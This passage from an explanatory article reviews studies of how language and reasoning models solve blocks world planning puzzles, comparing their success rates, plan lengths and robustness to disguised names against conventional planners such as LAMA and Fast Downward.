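Early results were poor. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested ten ordinary language models on 600 PlanBench instances with three to five blocks. The best model solved 62.6%. When misleading words replaced the names of the actions and predicates, no model reached 5%, and telling GPT-4 what each word stood for raised its score only to 10%.

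One of the first reasoning models, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of small instances with the normal names, 52.8% with misleading words and 37.3% with random strings. On 110 larger instances, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps, it solved 23.6%, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 steps. It also wrote full plans for 54 of 100 unsolvable instances. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 small instances in about a quarter of a second each, at almost no cost, while o1-preview took 40 seconds per instance and cost $42 per hundred.

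Small instances with normal names are now easy for good models. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* that QwQ-32B, a mid-sized reasoning model, solved 96% of 300 four-block puzzles. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, solved 92%.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added blocks until the reasoning models failed, giving each model 25 attempts at each size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 failed completely with 30 or more blocks. The models also began to write less reasoning near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, although they were well below their output limit.

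Unlike ordinary blocks world, their puzzle has only three places for stacks, so the usual method of spreading all the blocks out on the table is impossible. Half of the blocks start in the first stack and half in the second, and the goal is to interleave them in the first. With four blocks this takes at least seven moves, but it could be done in four on a table with room for every block.

Another method works at every size, though. A solver can move the first stack to the empty place with its order intact, using the second stack as temporary storage, and then take blocks from the two stacks alternately. This requires 2N − 1 moves for N blocks, or 59 for thirty, so the problem's inherent difficulty can't explain the failures at thirty blocks.

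In a reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the same study had no solution, and long answers to Tower of Hanoi could exceed output limits. But output limits can't explain the blocks world failures, because at Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move for Tower of Hanoi, 59 moves take about 600 tokens, and the models could write 64,000.

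The objection to the blocks world prompt is more serious. The prompt asked for the minimum number of moves, but the checker accepted any valid plan. A model that followed the instructions therefore attempted a harder problem than the one the team scored. The revised paper prints a prompt without this request and still reports a collapse at 30 blocks. It also leaves out the unsolvable river crossings, which *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had criticised too.

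In Lawsen's own experiment, models wrote a short program for Tower of Hanoi instead of listing every move. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found that token limits were not the main constraint on Tower of Hanoi. Neither involved blocks, so the replies weaken the study's general conclusion more than its result for blocks.

### Forty-five new instances, up to 477 blocks

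For the 2026 version of their study, Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new instances for each of eight domains from the 2023 Learning Track, using the competition's range of sizes. Because the instances were new, no model could have memorised their solutions.

Each prompt contained the rules and the instance in PDDL, solved examples from two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. The models had one attempt and no tools, and a validator checked every plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes, one processor core and 8 GiB of memory per instance. In a second test, random strings replaced every name, which does not affect a conventional planner. The table shows how many of the 45 blocks world instances each system solved.

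| Solver | Normal names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 29 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 |
| LAMA (planner) | 28 | 28 |
| DecStar (planner) | 26 | 26 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

If the sizes are spread as in the competition, about 15 instances have at most 30 blocks and another 15 have 31 to 150. If so, Gemini 3 Pro must have solved at least five with 160 or more, and GPT-5 at least six with more than 30, the size at which the models in the Apple study had failed. The largest instance in the test set has 477 blocks, and the longest plan LAMA found has 1,194 steps, but these figures don't show that a language model solved the hardest instances.

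Gemini 3 Pro's 78% is close to the 79% that Müller and colleagues' graph network achieved on the competition's own instances. Aichmüller and colleagues' lookahead policy solved all of those instances. Language models have therefore outperformed the best general-purpose planners in this domain, but not the best policies trained for it.

Across all eight domains, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 instances and Scorpion Maidu, the strongest planner, solved 234. But the model did much worse than the planners in some domains. In Rovers, where several vehicles collect and transmit data, it solved 16 instances while LAMA solved 34.

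The planners also need far less computing power. They often finish in seconds on a single core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-card memory. The newest model tested was Gemini 3.1 Pro, so models released later in 2026 may well do better.

### Recognising the domain in disguise

Replacing normal names with random strings seriously impaired DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 but not the newest Gemini models. Gemini 3 Pro solved four more blocks world instances with random strings than with normal names, but it had only one attempt per instance, so the difference could easily be chance.

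Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that the disguise often failed. The model consistently identified blocks world, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from the structure of their rules, but never the other four domains. A good score on disguised blocks world may therefore come partly from what the model remembers about the undisguised version.

The other domains suggest that memory isn't the whole explanation. When random strings replaced the normal names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven fewer instances in both groups, falling from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it didn't. The model could therefore solve many problems without knowing which domain they came from.

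### Are the plans as short as possible?

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) examines plan length as well as success. The team works at Google DeepMind and tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each instance lists its blocks in shuffled order, so the model has to work out how the towers are arranged from scattered atoms. The goal concerns only some of the blocks, and the rest are obstacles or irrelevant.

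In most of the tests, no two goal blocks start in the same tower. The shortest plan then has

2 × (number of blocks on top of the goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

steps. Each obstacle goes to the table, which takes two steps, and every goal block except the lowest moves once. In the smallest instance of the combined test, for example, b3 has to go on top of b16. There are seven blocks above b3 and three above b16, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 steps.

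The paper reports that the model follows the theoretical optimum with "near-perfect precision". The results in its appendix are more mixed.

| Test | Range of sizes | Valid plans | Shortest plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taller towers | 12 towers, 8 to about 1,000 blocks high | 13 of 48 | 13 |
| More goal blocks, one per tower | 4 to 207 towers | 14 of 43 | 9 |
| More goal blocks, two per tower | 2 to 100 towers | 18 of 50 | 5 |
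| Everything increased together | 6 towers of 5–10 blocks to 98 of 54–59 | 16 of 33 | 16 |

Altogether, 61 of 174 plans (35%) were valid, and 43 were as short as possible. The claim about precision is true of the valid plans in the first and last tests. It is much less true when there are many goal blocks, as one valid plan took 456 steps when 268 would have been enough. The main text gives a success rate of about 58% for both tests with more goal blocks, but the appendix counts come to 33% and 36%.

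Even so, the tallest towers that the model handled in blocks world had about 310 blocks each, or some 3,700 blocks in all, and its plan of 619 steps was the shortest possible. The plan had to move only about 310 of those blocks, so the instance required less planning than its size suggests, but the model still had to pick out the right tower from thousands of shuffled atoms.

Finding the shortest plan is also much easier here than in general. With one goal block per tower, the deadlocks that make the general problem NP-hard cannot occur, and clearing each goal block and then stacking is always optimal. When the towers had two goal blocks each, this method no longer guaranteed a shortest plan, and only 5 of the model's 18 successful plans were as short as possible. Most of the other 13 were between 20% and 35% longer than necessary.

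The comparison with conventional planners also needs care. Bohnet and colleagues allowed both planners 60 seconds per instance, whereas LAMA had 30 minutes in the previous study. The optimal planner, A* with LM-Cut, solved only the smallest tall-tower instances. Unlike Gemini, it has to prove that no shorter plan exists, so its failure to finish within a minute is weak evidence about which is better at finding short plans.

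LAMA found shorter plans than Gemini on some instances, although it isn't designed to find the shortest ones. With two goal blocks in each of eight towers, LAMA found the shortest plan, at 84 steps, while Gemini took 110. With twelve or more towers, Gemini's plans were shorter wherever both succeeded, and it solved eight instances that were too large for LAMA.

### One wrong step in several hundred

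The model's reasoning grew in proportion to the length of the plan, at about 47 tokens per step. Bohnet and colleagues take this as evidence that the model works through the problem one step at a time. Summaries of its reasoning support this interpretation, since in them the model lists the blocks above each goal block and then deals with them in order. However, the full reasoning isn't available, and the summaries can't show everything the model did.

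The paper's results suggest that many failures were near misses, although it describes the limit as a sudden change from perfect plans to complete failure. Of the 20 failed blocks world plans it lists for tall towers, ten had exactly as many steps as the shortest valid plan. An invalid plan of the right length probably has a few mistakes, perhaps naming the wrong block, rather than a wrong overall approach. Other failures were much worse, such as a plan of 55 steps where 1,321 were needed.

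A single bad step is enough to make any plan written in one go fail, so a model that has learned a correct method can still fail on long plans.

Results from models that write programs support this explanation. Corrêa's online leaderboard covers models that write a heuristic, a function that guides a simple search by estimating how far each state is from the goal. GPT-5 wrote 25 heuristics, and the one that did best on training instances solved 79 of the competition's 90 blocks world instances, while LAMA solved 55. When GPT-5 wrote the plans itself, it solved 21 of 45 instances drawn from the same range of sizes.

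*Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026), whose tests include instances with 100 blocks, similarly found that models were much more accurate when they wrote a formal description of the problem than when they wrote the plan. In both cases, ordinary software carries out the hundreds of steps in which a language model might make a mistake.

### A remembered recipe or reasoning from the rules?

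In blocks world, Gemini's reasoning often follows the familiar strategy of unstacking everything and then rebuilding. Corrêa and colleagues point out that this strategy ignores any part of the goal that is already in place. A few lines of code can carry it out almost instantly, so success on large instances doesn't prove that a model searches for a plan. The model may have recalled the strategy from its training text and followed it carefully.

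Gemini 3 Pro can adapt the recipe, though. In the instance with 3,700 blocks, it cleared only the tower that mattered, whereas taking every tower apart would have needed more than 7,000 steps. It also solved instances in a version of the tests that replaced blocks and towers with an abstract graph whose nodes could be detached and reattached. For tall towers, it solved 14 of 48 instances in this version and 13 in the original. The graph has the same structure as the towers, so the model could still have recognised the problem, but the result shows that it can apply the method without the usual words.

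Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for more direct evidence inside one model, QwQ-32B. They gave it the same four-block puzzles with 15 different sets of substitute names, including one in which "attack" meant picking up a block. When the names were random strings, the model identified the puzzles as blocks world and needed only about 2,000 tokens of reasoning. It showed no sign of doing so with the other sets, where its reasoning typically ran to 15,000 tokens or more.

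In those cases, the researchers examined the network's internal numbers for each disguised action. As the reasoning went on, the numbers for the same action under different names became more alike, which suggests that they came to represent what the action did. To test whether this helped, the researchers copied the numbers from late in successful attempts into the early stages of new ones, and accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%.

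This is good evidence that a model can work out the meaning of unfamiliar rules as it reasons, at least with four blocks. But the ability was unreliable. Accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the disguise, whereas a conventional planner would have given the same answer every time. Accuracy was lowest when the new words suggested a different story, such as planting and harvesting.

The two explanations are compatible, because a model could recognize blocks world from its rules and then use a remembered strategy. Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to do this when given random strings. A tester could separate the two explanations by changing the rules so that the remembered strategy no longer works. The three-stack puzzle already does this, because it leaves no room to spread the blocks out. DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the puzzle's 30-block instances, yet it solved 19 of 45 instances of ordinary blocks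 world, probably including at least four with more than 30 blocks. The two studies used different prompts, so the contrast is only suggestive. Running the three-stack puzzle on newer models would show whether they can find a new strategy when the remembered one fails.
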